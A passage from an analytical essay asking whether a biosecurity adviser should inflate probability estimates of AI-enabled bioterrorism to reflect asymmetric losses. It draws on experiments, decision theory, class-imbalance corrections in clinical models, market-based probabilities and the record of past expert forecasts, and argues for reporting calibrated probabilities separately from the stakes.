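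Strong beliefs might also motivate people in a way that accurate ones don't. A minister who understands that a 1 percent risk justifies a stockpile may still put off buying it. This is the most plausible reason to think an organisation could benefit from a false belief, because the people in it do neglect unlikely dangers. But an agency can set deadlines, run exercises and pay staff to prepare without persuading them that an attack is likely.

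Fear might not make them choose better precautions either. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that people who face a fearsome risk often neglect its probability and exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. A minister already frightened of an engineered epidemic might therefore react much the same way to a probability of 1 percent as to one of 10 percent. The adviser would then gain little by raising the estimate, and would do more good by checking how much harm each precaution would prevent.

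The best candidates for useful false beliefs are optimistic rather than fearful. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, looked for misbeliefs that were adaptive in themselves and that cautious behaviour alone could not replace. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions qualified. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs, for example about one's own abilities. Staff at an AI company who had this kind of bias would be more likely to overestimate their safeguards than to exaggerate the danger of their models.

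A third possible constraint is the brain circuitry needed to weigh evidence correctly in every situation, which McKay and Efferson suggest might use more resources than its benefits justify. They leave it to others to find out whether it does. For a government, the extra calculation is trivial. The hard part is estimating what a precaution would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Inflating the probability requires the same estimates, because without some idea of the loss ratio, the adviser couldn't know whether to raise her 1 percent to 2, 10 or 50 percent.

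Time pressure could matter in an emergency, because a guard with seconds to react to a suspicious package can't work out expected losses. But an agency can do the calculation in advance and give the guard a simple rule, such as to clear the room whenever a package shows certain signs. The guard can follow it without believing that most such packages are dangerous.

### Experiments on severity and estimated probability

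Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether people exaggerate the probability of terrible events even when it doesn't help them. In their online experiments, every participant could see the true probability.

In the first, participants looked at a picture of an orchard with over 2,000 cells, each representing an apple tree and coloured one of two ways to show whether its fruit was good or bad. Half the participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit in the orchard. The others read that the bad apples were only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that a randomly picked apple would come from a bad tree, for three pictures in which bad trees made up less than 5 percent, half, or more than 90 percent of the orchard. There were too many trees to count in the time allowed,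 but the right answer did not depend on which story a participant had read.

The participants who read about poison gave higher estimates for all three pictures. Harris and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with new participants, and again when they changed the colours, the proportions of bad trees and some of the wording. The average difference was about 3 to 5 percentage points, according to a rough calculation from the reported statistics. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the second and third results only narrowly reached the usual 5 percent significance level.

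Two related experiments, which the published article leaves out, used a different story and produced no effect. In the story, a bomber low on fuel had to drop its bomb over either a city or empty fields. A river ran through the middle, and the bomb would not explode if it landed there. Participants gave much the same estimates of the chance that the bomb would miss the river, whether a miss would kill everyone in the city or harm nobody.

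One difference between the stories is that the farmer could still do something to protect his daughter, while nobody could do anything about the bomb. In a further experiment, 192 participants all read about the poisonous apples. Some read that the farmer had no feasible way left to keep his daughter safe. The rest read that he had asked for an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her. Those who read about the fence gave higher estimates, except for the orchard that was almost entirely poisonous.

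The last experiment varied both severity and control. Participants estimated the chance that debris from air force training flights would fall on land rather than in a river. When the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for the estimate, people gave a higher figure if the land was a crowded town than if it was wasteland. When the air force had no other site available, the kind of land made no significant difference. This fits the idea that control matters, but the standard test for whether severity had a larger effect when the air force could still choose was not significant. A second test, which compared the controllable disaster with the other three cases together, supported the prediction, but it could have done so even if severity and control had each raised estimates independently.

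Harris and colleagues explain their results by asymmetric loss. If the farmer underestimates the danger from poisonous apples, he may not protect his daughter, while overestimating it would only lead him to take an unnecessary precaution. People therefore shift their estimates towards the less harmful error, but only when someone can act on those estimates. If fear itself raised the estimates, the poisonous orchard should have had the same effect whether or not the farmer could act. Harris and colleagues conclude that the value people place on an outcome does not intrinsically bias their estimates of its probability.

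The participants who gave the farmer higher estimates were in much the same position as the adviser. Someone with a decision to make had asked them for a number, and they gave a larger one when the danger was deadly. The experiments suggest that keeping the estimate separate from the stakes is hardest when ministers are waiting for her advice, which is when she has to do it.

The results do not show whether the participants believed the higher numbers or only reported them. Those who contacted the researchers afterwards wanted to know how accurate they had been, which suggests they were not knowingly exaggerating, but only a minority got in touch. An experimenter could learn more by paying participants under a proper scoring rule.

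Applying these results to very small probabilities is also risky. Participants answered on a scale that rose in steps of 5 percentage points, so nobody could choose 1 percent. In the first two experiments, even people who read about sour apples put the chance at 13 percent on average when fewer than 5 percent of the trees were bad. That error is larger than the effect of severity. So an estimate that looks too high may have a cause other than fear of a miss.

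Four related experiments with pleasant outcomes found no sign of wishful thinking. *Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) later examined how severity affects people's reading of words such as "unlikely", which is a separate question from how they estimate a probability they can see. Even a reliable severity effect would not show that people had inherited it. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) lists three possible reasons why people hold unjustified beliefs and make harmful choices. They may be responding to the costs of different errors today, have biases that evolved to manage such costs in the past, or have learned from other people. Harris and colleagues' explanation requires only the first.

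### How biodefence differs from a smoke detector

The smoke detector principle justifies frequent false alarms only when each one costs little. *Fear and Overreaction*, Schneier's discussion of security, quotes Nesse's explanation that defences look overresponsive because they are "inexpensive" compared with the harm they prevent. A small team that monitors biological threats fits that description, but broad restrictions on research, which cost 100 times as much in the earlier illustration, do not. A defence can also become dangerous in itself. Nesse's example is fever, which helps the body fight infection but can cause seizures if it rises too high. He concludes that when too much of a defence would be catastrophic, the body should lean towards too little.

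Nesse doesn't assume that every precaution passes the test. He mentions that some towns in the central United States advised their citizens to buy tape to seal their windows against a very unlikely chemical attack. He also discusses the common ban on parking next to fire hydrants. The chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000, and he suspects that the parking lost over the decades is worth far more than the benefit of the ban. He suggests that communities might be safer if they installed parking meters by the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

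People can move a smoke detector that goes off every time someone cooks, and animals gradually stop fleeing from a noise they hear repeatedly without coming to harm. A government that prepares for an engineered epidemic gets almost no feedback of this kind, so it may spend decades on unnecessary precautions without finding out.

False alarms can also make further false alarms more likely. According to Nesse, people who have a panic attack react as though they had met a real danger. They become more watchful, which makes another attack more likely, and some end up afraid to leave home. Officials could make a similar mistake if they treated their own past warnings as evidence of a threat. Suppose an agency inflates an estimate, a second agency takes precautions because of it, and the first then cites those precautions as evidence that others are worried too. The estimate could keep rising even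 though nobody has learned anything new about terrorists.

Evolution also prepared people for dangers other than AI-enabled bioterrorism. Nesse describes how the kidneys retain fluid when blood pressure falls, which helped people in the past because the usual cause was dehydration. In a patient with heart failure, the same response makes the illness worse. Our ancestors never had to judge whether someone could make a virus with a chatbot's help, so there is no reason to expect an inherited level of fear to suit that threat. It could as easily be too low as too high, since a report about laboratory skills may arouse less fear than a snake does.

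Even if overrating threats worked well in the past, that would not justify ministers in doing it now. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whereas ministers are responsible for the lives and money of people who are mostly unrelated to them. An inherited tendency to overrate threats would help to explain why the adviser put the risk at 10 percent, but it would not be evidence that the risk was that high. If she discovered she had this tendency, she would have a reason to lower her estimate.

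## Whether raising the estimate and lowering the threshold come to the same thing

Suppose one animal flees when danger seems more likely than not, but perceives a 1 percent risk as just over 50 percent. Another perceives the risk correctly and flees at 1 percent. Both run from the same noises. Someone who wants to inflate estimates of bioterrorism can likewise argue that if ministers take the same precautions either way, it is hard to see what harm the higher number does. This is the best argument against keeping the estimate separate from the threshold, and it is correct for a single yes-or-no decision.

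### One decision, two methods

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of an attack exceeds F/(F + M), which is the same as saying that the odds, p/(1 − p), exceed F/M. Multiplying both sides by the loss ratio M/F gives

(M/F) × p/(1 − p) > 1.

Odds above 1 mean a probability above 50 percent. So a minister who multiplies the odds by the loss ratio and acts above 50 percent will always make the same choice as one who leaves the estimate alone and acts above F/(F + M). The table shows this for a loss ratio of 100. Its last column shows what happens if the minister receives the inflated figure but still uses the 0.99 percent threshold.

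| Believed probability | Inflated figure | Act on belief above 0.99 percent? | Act on inflated figure above 50 percent? | Act on inflated figure above 0.99 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 percent | 0.5 percent | No | No | No |
| 0.1 percent | 9 percent | No | No | Yes |
| 0.3 percent | 23 percent | No | No | Yes |
| 1.5 percent | 60 percent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ministers who act alike may still hold different beliefs. One who puts the annual chance of an attack at 1 percent and has a loss ratio of 100 behaves like one who puts it at 9.2 percent and has a ratio of 10. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The first minister, for example, thinks there is a 90 percent chance of ten years without an attack, while the second thinks the chance is 38 percent.

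Statisticians have tested the equivalence on real data because programmers often face the same choice. When a disease is rare, a model that flags only patients with a risk above 50 percent will miss most of the sick ones. One common remedy is to rebalance the training data by discarding healthy patients or duplicating sick ones until the two groups are equal. The other is to leave the data alone and lower the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem about how to change the proportions of the two groups in the training data so that an ordinary classifier takes unequal losses into account.

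In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) compared lowering the threshold with rebalancing the training data, which raises the estimates. They used records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of them malignant. With the original data and a 50 percent threshold, their models flagged about 30 percent of the malignant tumours and 4 percent of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19.2 percent, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had a similar effect to rebalancing the data and keeping the threshold at 50 percent. Either way, the models flagged 69 to 75 percent of the malignant tumours and 22 to 26 percent of the benign ones. Rebalancing did not make the models better at telling the two apart.

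Rebalancing the training data distorted the predicted probabilities. The data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so making the groups equal should multiply the predicted odds of cancer by about 4.2. The errors that van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured correspond to factors of 3.7 to 4.5. At thresholds of 30 percent or more, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to treat nobody. A doctor who used these models to refer women with a risk above 30 percent would have referred those with an actual risk above about 9 percent.

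The later *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examined a range of published clinical prediction tasks and also concluded that doctors can get many of the supposed benefits of rebalancing by adjusting the threshold on a calibrated model.

### Counting the stakes twice

The two are equivalent only if the minister acts when the probability is above 50 percent, and he has no reason to use that threshold unless somebody has told him to. If he has read that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, he will apply a threshold of 0.99 percent to whatever probability he receives. If he then receives the surveyed experts' baseline of 0.3 percent raised to 23 percent, he will buy the stockpile, although it isn't worth its cost at 0.3 percent.

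The adviser has multiplied the odds by 100 and the minister has lowered his threshold to match the same loss ratio, so together they act as though the ratio were 100 × 100, or 10,000. The effective threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 percent. Every published median discussed so far is above that, and so are the probabilities of a great many threats that nobody worries about. Suppose a government faces 1,000 unrelated threats, each with a probability of 0.02 percent and its own stockpile to buy. Under this threshold it would buy them all, spending 1,000 units to prevent about 20 units of expected harm.

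This can happen even when both people are reasonable. Each makes a correction that would be right if the other had not made it too, and neither can tell from the number alone whether the other has. It can also happen within an agency. If an analyst, her manager and the adviser each multiply the odds by 10 to be safe, a belief of 0.3 percent reaches the minister as 75 percent.

### Readers with different loss ratios

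A minister who follows the 50 percent rule is only one reader of the adviser's estimates. Suppose the adviser inflates her estimates by a factor of 100 and sends them to two departments. For the first, a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act when the probability of an attack is above 9.1 percent. For the second, a miss is 1,000 times as bad, so it should act above 0.1 percent.

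Suppose the first department receives 1,000 warnings of threats with a true probability of 1.5 percent. It sees an estimate of 60 percent and acts every time. About 985 of its responses are false alarms, so it loses 985 units, whereas ignoring every warning would have lost 150. The second department receives 1,000 warnings of threats with a true probability of 0.3 percent, sees an estimate of 23 percent and does nothing. It misses three threats and loses 3,000 units, whereas acting every time would have lost 997. The same multiplier therefore makes the first department too cautious and the second too relaxed. If they had been given the true probabilities, each could have applied its own threshold.

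*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) generalises this. It considers a forecaster who gives a long series of probabilities to people whose losses she does not know. Each person's regret is how much more they lose by trusting her forecasts than by trusting a forecaster who announces the event's long-run frequency every time. The two departments have large regrets, 835 and 2,003 units, which would keep growing in proportion to the number of warnings. The paper shows that if forecasts are well calibrated, average regret shrinks towards zero for every user whose losses have an upper limit. A forecaster who aims only for a good score under one rule, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee this.

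Calibration is sufficient for serving every user well but not necessary, since some miscalibrated forecasts also do so, though the two departments show that the adviser's do not. The theorem also concerns long series of forecasts, and bioterrorism offers very few outcomes. Even at the fastest rate Kleinberg and colleagues achieve, where total regret grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, it could take around a million forecasts for the guaranteed average regret to fall to a thousandth of the worst loss. For the second department, that equals the loss from one false alarm. The theorem therefore supports calibration as an aim more than it supports confidence in a particular forecast.

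### Comparisons, safeguards and new evidence

Officials also do things with a probability other than compare it with a threshold, and inflated figures can mislead them in each case.

Ministers use probability estimates to compare risks. Suppose a health department puts the annual risk of a natural epidemic at 2 percent, and the adviser estimates the risk of an equally deadly attack at 1 percent but reports it as 50 percent. Ministers will prepare for the attack first, though the natural epidemic is twice as likely. If the health department raised its odds by the same factor, the ranking would be right, but the figures would be 67 and 50 percent, and the epidemic would look only a third more likely.

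They also add risks together. If a lone attacker, an organised group and a state each had a 1 percent chance of causing the year's only epidemic, the total would be 3 percent. The inflated figures add up to 151 percent.

The distortion matters most when officials judge safeguards. In the first survey's influenza scenario, the two safeguards cut the median expert's estimate of the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. Multiplying the odds by 100 changes those figures to 56 and 29 percent. The drop then appears to be 27 percentage points instead of 0.85, so an official who multiplied it by 100,000 deaths would credit the safeguards with saving about 27,000 lives a year instead of 850. An official who looked at the proportional change would undervalue the safeguards, because they would seem to remove 49 percent of the risk instead of 68 percent.

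Raising the estimate and lowering the threshold still lead to the same decision after new evidence arrives, as long as people update by Bayes' rule and keep acting when the inflated estimate is above 50 percent. Bayes' rule and the inflation both multiply the odds, so their order doesn't matter. If a trial halves the odds, an inflated estimate of 50 percent falls to about 34 percent, and the adviser would get the same figure by inflating the updated estimate of 0.5 percent.

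But evidence often arrives in other forms. The adviser forecast a 1.5 percent chance of an attack with a new AI ability and 0.2 percent without it. She gave the ability a 40 percent chance, so her average was 0.72 percent. Inflating that average gives 42 percent, but inflating the two forecasts first and then averaging them gives 34 percent. An official who averages her inflated 50 percent with another expert's honest 0.3 percent gets 25 percent, which isn't anyone's probability and doesn't correspond to any particular loss ratio.

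### Publishing the multiplier

Someone who defends inflating the estimate could answer most of these objections by publishing the multiplier, for example by writing "23 percent, with the odds multiplied by 100 because a miss is so harmful" in the memo. This would deceive nobody, and readers who weigh the losses differently could undo the multiplication and apply their own thresholds.

The adviser seems to gain nothing by this. Her memo contains the same information as one that gives the probability and the loss ratio separately, but readers have to do a calculation to extract it. They may also lose some precision. If she rounds to the nearest percentage point, an inflated 98 percent could stand for any belief from 28 to 40 percent. Above all, ministers who do the calculation will recover the small number she expected them to ignore, and those who don't will probably misread the inflated one.

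She could give ministers a single number by reporting the ratio of the stockpile's expected benefit to its cost. If the stockpile would prevent 101 units of harm if there is an attack, and costs 1 unit, the ratio is 0.3 when the probability of an attack is 0.3 percent and 1.5 when it is 1.5 percent. Ministers should buy the stockpile when the ratio is above 1. The ratio combines the likelihood and the stakes, as the inflated figure does, but nobody will mistake it for the chance of an attack.

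People may also fail to undo an adjustment even when they have an exact record of it. Programmers can keep such a record when they rebalance training data, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one popular rebalancing method, cites simulations in which recalibration could not always restore accurate probabilities.

#### The example of financial markets

Some economists do recommend a blended number. *Market-Based Probabilities* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis paper, advises policymakers to weight possible futures by probabilities inferred from the prices of options and other assets. These prices reflect both how likely people think an event is and how much they would value money if it happened. Suppose an epidemic has a 1 percent chance, and an extra dollar would be worth five times as much to households during one. The market-based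 probability would be about 4.8 percent, the same as the inflation formula gives for a ratio of 5.

Feldman and colleagues do not deny that such numbers may forecast badly. They argue that a policymaker acting for households should care about more than forecasts, since people sensibly pay a lot for flood insurance even when they think a flood is very unlikely. They prove that, under certain conditions, a policymaker who weighs benefits by market-based probabilities chooses the same policy as one who uses households' real beliefs to maximise their expected welfare. The extra value of goods in a disaster is counted only once, through the probabilities, because the policymaker measures the benefits in goods.

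Feldman and colleagues also address the problem of readers with different losses. Someone who especially fears a disaster can buy more insurance against it, and people keep trading until they all place the same relative value on an extra dollar in each possible future. That is a good answer for investors, but two government departments with different loss ratios cannot trade until their valuations match. Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge that they have to extrapolate the part of the distribution that usually interests policymakers most, because investors trade few options on extreme outcomes.

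In *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions*, a reply from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Armenter (2015) shows that the equivalence can fail for yes-or-no choices. In his example, a government is deciding whether to build a dam, and there is a 5 percent chance of heavy rain. Without the dam, households have 1 unit of goods if it rains, because of flooding, and 5 if it is sunny. The dam would give them another 9.5 units if it rains, partly by irrigating valuable crops, and take away half a unit if it is sunny. On Armenter's assumptions about how much households value goods, the government should build it.

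The market-based probability of rain, however, depends on what people expect the government to do. If they expect no dam, they will badly need goods if it rains, and the probability is about 21 percent. If they expect the dam, they will be better off in the rain than in the sun, and the probability is about 2 percent. The dam looks well worth building at 21 percent but not at 2 percent, although the actual chance of rain is 5 percent in both cases. An inflated estimate of bioterrorism would have the same problem, because a good stockpile makes a later attack less harmful. The multiplier applied to the estimate would have to change every time ministers took a precaution, even if the threat stayed the same.

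Armenter also finds that the equivalence generally fails for benefits other than money unless the policymaker already knows the best policy. Most of the benefit of preparing for an epidemic is lives saved. Armenter still thinks market prices are useful as one source of information.

People in finance who want a forecast from these numbers have to separate the two components again. The economist D'Amico told MNI, a financial news service, that readers should not take raw market quotes for future interest rates "at face value" and should distinguish what investors expect from the extra return they demand for bearing risk.

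### If ministers ignore small probabilities

The adviser may accept all this and still worry that an honest estimate of 1 percent will lead to too little action. Suppose ministers ignore any risk below 5 percent, whatever the stakes. They will wrongly refuse the stockpile at 1 percent, and if she can't persuade them to change their rule, reporting a higher number would lead to a better decision.

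This is a coherent argument for inflating the estimate, but it doesn't justify multiplying the odds by the loss ratio. To make a 5 percent threshold work like a 0.99 percent one, she should multiply the odds by about 5.3, which turns 1 percent into just over 5. The right multiplier depends on how badly ministers misjudge small risks, which she would have to know fairly exactly. If they were already applying the correct threshold, the same multiplier would in effect lower it to 0.19 percent, and they would buy the stockpile at the experts' baseline of 0.3 percent. The benefit would also end if ministers noticed and started to discount her figures.

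Research on how officials respond to numerical probabilities gives her limited guidance. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran experiments with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers. In one, officials read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue hostages. Half saw the chances in words, such as "likely," and half in numbers, such as 65 percent. They then rated their support for the operation, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

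Friedman and colleagues found that numerical estimates reduced support for acting, although critics had warned that numbers would make weak evidence look scientific and encourage rash action. In a group of 199 officials who read only about the hostages, average support for the raid was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words, while support for waiting was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. Among the other 208 officials, who read three scenarios, numbers lowered support by only 0.1 points on average, which was not statistically significant. A larger sample of the public showed a clear drop of 0.45 points.

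For bioterrorism, numbers might make officials readier to buy a stockpile if the finding reflects greater caution about risk, but might lead them to refuse it if the finding reflects reluctance to approve anything new. Friedman and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. The experiment also doesn't show whether ministers treat 1 percent as zero, because the hostage scenario relied on chances such as 50, 65 and 80 percent, and the lowest term on the verbal scale, "remote," covered everything up to 14 percent. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's work on fear suggests that some ministers will instead overreact to a 1 percent chance.

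In a second experiment, officials estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, again in words or in numbers. Those who used numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse on average, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was concentrated among the least accurate officials and was not significant among those who did better than the median. So the adviser's precise 0.3 percent may sometimes reflect too much confidence that an attack won't happen, which is a reason to check the estimate, though not to raise it automatically. Some of these errors seem easy to reduce. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on a study of 1,894 national security officials in which two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements of uncertainty.

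The adviser can also make a small risk easier to notice without changing it, for instance by stating it over a longer period. A constant risk of 1 percent a year is about 18 percent over 20 years, and 0.3 percent a year is about 6 percent. The longer period can change the right decision too. If one payment of 1 unit buys a stockpile that lasts 20 years, ministers should compare the 6 percent with the 0.99 percent threshold and buy it. If they have to pay 1 unit every year, the longer period doesn't change the decision, and comparing a 20-year risk with a one-year cost would be another way of inflating the estimate. An annual figure for 2028 may be a poor guide to 2048, given how fast AI is changing.

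Or she could report expected deaths. A 0.3 percent annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 300 expected deaths a year, which ministers can compare with deaths from more familiar causes. She would need to explain that such epidemics would cause no deaths in nearly every year and a catastrophe in a few, and that the stockpile would prevent only some of the deaths. Friedman and colleagues compared words with percentages and didn't test either of these formats, so their results don't show whether either would persuade ministers to act.

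## Blame, incentives and the credibility of warnings

So far the adviser has inflated her probability estimates knowingly. An expert can also overstate a threat without noticing, because a missed attack may end her career, while nobody is likely to trace a false warning back to her.

Suppose the true risk of an attack is 1 percent a year. Over an analyst's 30-year career, there is about a 26 percent chance of at least one attack. If one happens, investigators will read her old memos and an estimate of 0.3 percent will look bad, whereas nobody will ask why she wrote 3 percent if none happens. She can exaggerate the risk without deciding to, because she makes dozens of small judgements on the way to her number and the higher answer feels safer each time. In a model like Righetti's, which multiplies five uncertain factors to get a probability, raising each factor by half multiplies the result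 by about 7.6.

Tetlock and Mellers observe in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that underpredicting a big event usually brings more blame than overpredicting it. They write that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim.

### The cycle of misses and false alarms

Blame can also push in the other direction. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a cycle that begins when critics attack an agency for missing a threat. The agency lowers its response criterion, so it warns more readily and issues more false alarms. Once it has a reputation for crying wolf, it raises the criterion again and is more likely to miss the next threat. Tetlock and Mellers call this the "beta-shift cycle", after a symbol for the response criterion. The agency moves back and forth along the same ROC curve without getting any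 better at telling real threats from background.

Hindsight keeps the cycle going. People who know that an event happened tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was, and they judge decisions by their outcomes. An agency that reasonably estimated a 1 percent chance of an attack will probably look negligent if the attack occurs.

McClelland gives a naval example. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the plane but had not judged it hostile. In July 1988 the crew of another American warship in the Persian Gulf, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the Stark error probably made commanders more willing to fire. Experiments show that people shift their threshold for acting when the consequences of misses and false alarms change, but two incidents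 can't establish why the Vincennes crew fired.

McClelland also suggests that different groups of analysts have learned different lessons. Terrorism analysts learned that avoiding blame for a miss matters much more than avoiding false alarms, and relearned it after the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009. Analysts who warn about weapons of mass destruction learned the opposite from the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, and may now be slow to make strong claims. McClelland offers this as a plausible account, without measurements. Bioterrorism analysts belong to both groups, so it is hard to say which error they would try harder to avoid.

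Switching between criteria makes a warning team catch fewer threats for the same rate of false alarms, even if its sensitivity never changes. The team in the earlier example, with a d' of 2, catches 10 threats in 100 at the strict criterion and 84 at the loose one. If it spends half its time at each, it catches 47 on average and raises false alarms in about 8 percent of innocent cases. If it kept to a single criterion with the same false-alarm rate, it would catch about 72.

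An agency can also protect itself by being vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical forecast about a change of leader in North Korea, worded so that its author could claim success after anything from an attack on Seoul to economic reform. They consider this vagueness a rational response to unfair blame, and they think neither analysts nor politicians have much reason to give it up on their own.

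### Two forecasts of attacks that did not come

If fear of blame makes experts overstate threats, their old forecasts should be too high. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains one of the best-known sets of forecasts. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 security experts whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. The table gives their estimates in percent.

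| Type of attack, anywhere in the world | Median, next 5 years | Median, next 10 years | Mean, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10 | 20 | 29.2 |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 10 | 20 | 32.6 |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15 | 15 | 30.5 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25 | 40 | 39.8 |

The median for a chemical attack is the same over ten years as over five, which suggests that many of the answers were rough.

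No biological attack with numerous deaths and no nuclear or dirty-bomb attack took place in those ten years. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, remarked after four years that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to have been valid. That is too harsh on the typical respondent, because if the risk of a biological attack really was 20 percent over the decade, there was an 80 percent chance of no attack. The outcome favors an estimate of 2 percent over the median expert's 20 percent by a factor of only about 1.2. It is strong evidence only against the highest estimates, such as those of the four respondents who put the ten-year risk of a biological attack at 97 percent or more.

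The median answer to Lugar's question is equivalent to about 2.2 percent a year, seven times the 0.3 percent in the recent surveys of AI-enabled biorisk. Both figures could be right, because Lugar asked about attacks with "numerous fatalities", which could mean a few dozen, while the recent surveys asked about epidemics that kill 100,000 people.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to the survey, including a *Wall Street Journal* column by Carl Bialik. Bialik argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable and brings them prominence and funding. He added that politicians who commission such surveys usually want to raise awareness, and alarming results do that best.

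Some details of the survey fit his suspicion. Seventy-nine percent of respondents said their country spent too little on preventing the spread of these weapons, and none said it spent too much. When asked for the top priority, 27 of the 85 named the programme that Lugar had created with Senator Sam Nunn, or one of its aims. Nunn was also a respondent. But people who sincerely believe a threat is serious will also want to spend more on it, so these answers don't show that self-interest came first. Fear of personal blame is a weaker explanation, because Lugar published the respondents' names without linking them to their answers. He said he did not intend the survey as a scientific poll.

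Readers inflated the results further, perhaps without meaning to. Lugar never asked about the combined risk of all four kinds of attack. He inferred that it was as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten, but warned against simply compounding the separate answers, because the risks were not independent. Yet compounding the medians gives 48 and 67 percent, close to his figures. If the four risks rise and fall together, the ten-year total could be as low as 40 percent, the median for a dirty bomb alone. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, then reported the survey under a headline that gave a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although the median for any nuclear attack was 20 percent. Two decades later, Righetti attributed Lugar's five-year figure of 50 percent to the experts.

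In December 2008 a commission that Congress had set up on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism made a bolder forecast in its report *World at Risk*. Unless the world acted decisively and urgently, it said, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No attack of the kind it feared occurred. (Someone did post letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator in 2013, but they killed nobody.)

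If the commission put the probability at just over 50 percent, it allowed nearly an even chance of no attack, so the absence of one favours a sceptic's forecast of 5 percent over the commission's by a factor of about 1.9. In January 2010 the commission's own members gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack, so the commission would have a weak case for replying that governments acted in time. The commission's five-year forecast period falls within Lugar's ten-year period, so a critic can't count the same years without an attack as two separate failures. Together the two forecasts give some reason to suspect overstatement, but far too little evidence to measure it.

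### Rain forecasts

Weather forecasters make enough predictions for others to measure their bias. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim, 2008) checked the company's forecasts for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. Its probabilities between 40 and 90 percent for the next few days were well calibrated, but its low probabilities were too high. When it gave a 20 percent chance of rain, rain fell only about 5 percent of the time, so the forecast odds were nearly 5 times the actual odds.

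In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver attributes this to the audience. People get angry when they get wet after a forecast of sunshine, but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella for nothing. The Weather Channel's forecasts are therefore good evidence that forecasters may publish inflated numbers when one kind of error draws more complaints than the other, even if they learn the outcome every day. They aren't evidence of how much bioterrorism experts inflate their estimates, since those experts have different audiences and motives.

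### Forecasts that were too low

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's first biorisk survey expected AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. They underestimated how soon AI would gain this ability, which is evidence against the claim that people in the field overstate every part of the threat.

The experts' mistake could have distorted their risk estimates as much as substantial exaggeration would, because the median expert thought the ability would raise the annual risk fivefold. But this evidence comes from one question about one test, and someone can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still overestimate how much harm terrorists would do with it. Superforecasters, who have no career in biosecurity to protect, also expected the ability to arrive later than it did, so a general failure to anticipate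 AI progress explains the error better than incentives do.

There is also evidence that analysts can be well calibrated even when they may be blamed for errors. In a study discussed by Tetlock and Mellers, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who worked under accountability pressures, were surprisingly well calibrated. But 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and Tetlock and Mellers point out that many of the questions may have been easy, since analysts answered more than half of them with near-certainty and were right. The study therefore shows that analysts who answer for their work can be accurate about ordinary events, but it gives little idea of how well they would estimate a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe.

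### Biosecurity experts and superforecasters

Comparing experts' forecasts with outsiders' might help detect bias. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast catastrophes and tried to change one another's minds. Bridget Williams and the institute report the final estimates of the chance that natural or engineered pathogens will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The biorisk experts put it at 1.01 percent and the superforecasters at 0.012 percent, a ratio of more than 80.

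The gap looks like what Bialik would have predicted, but it has other possible explanations. The institute recruited some of the experts through organisations that study existential risk, and Williams expects them to be more worried than typical biosecurity specialists. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey, so the median is one person's answer. As in the surveys of AI-enabled biorisk, people who already worried about the danger may also have been more likely to specialise in it.

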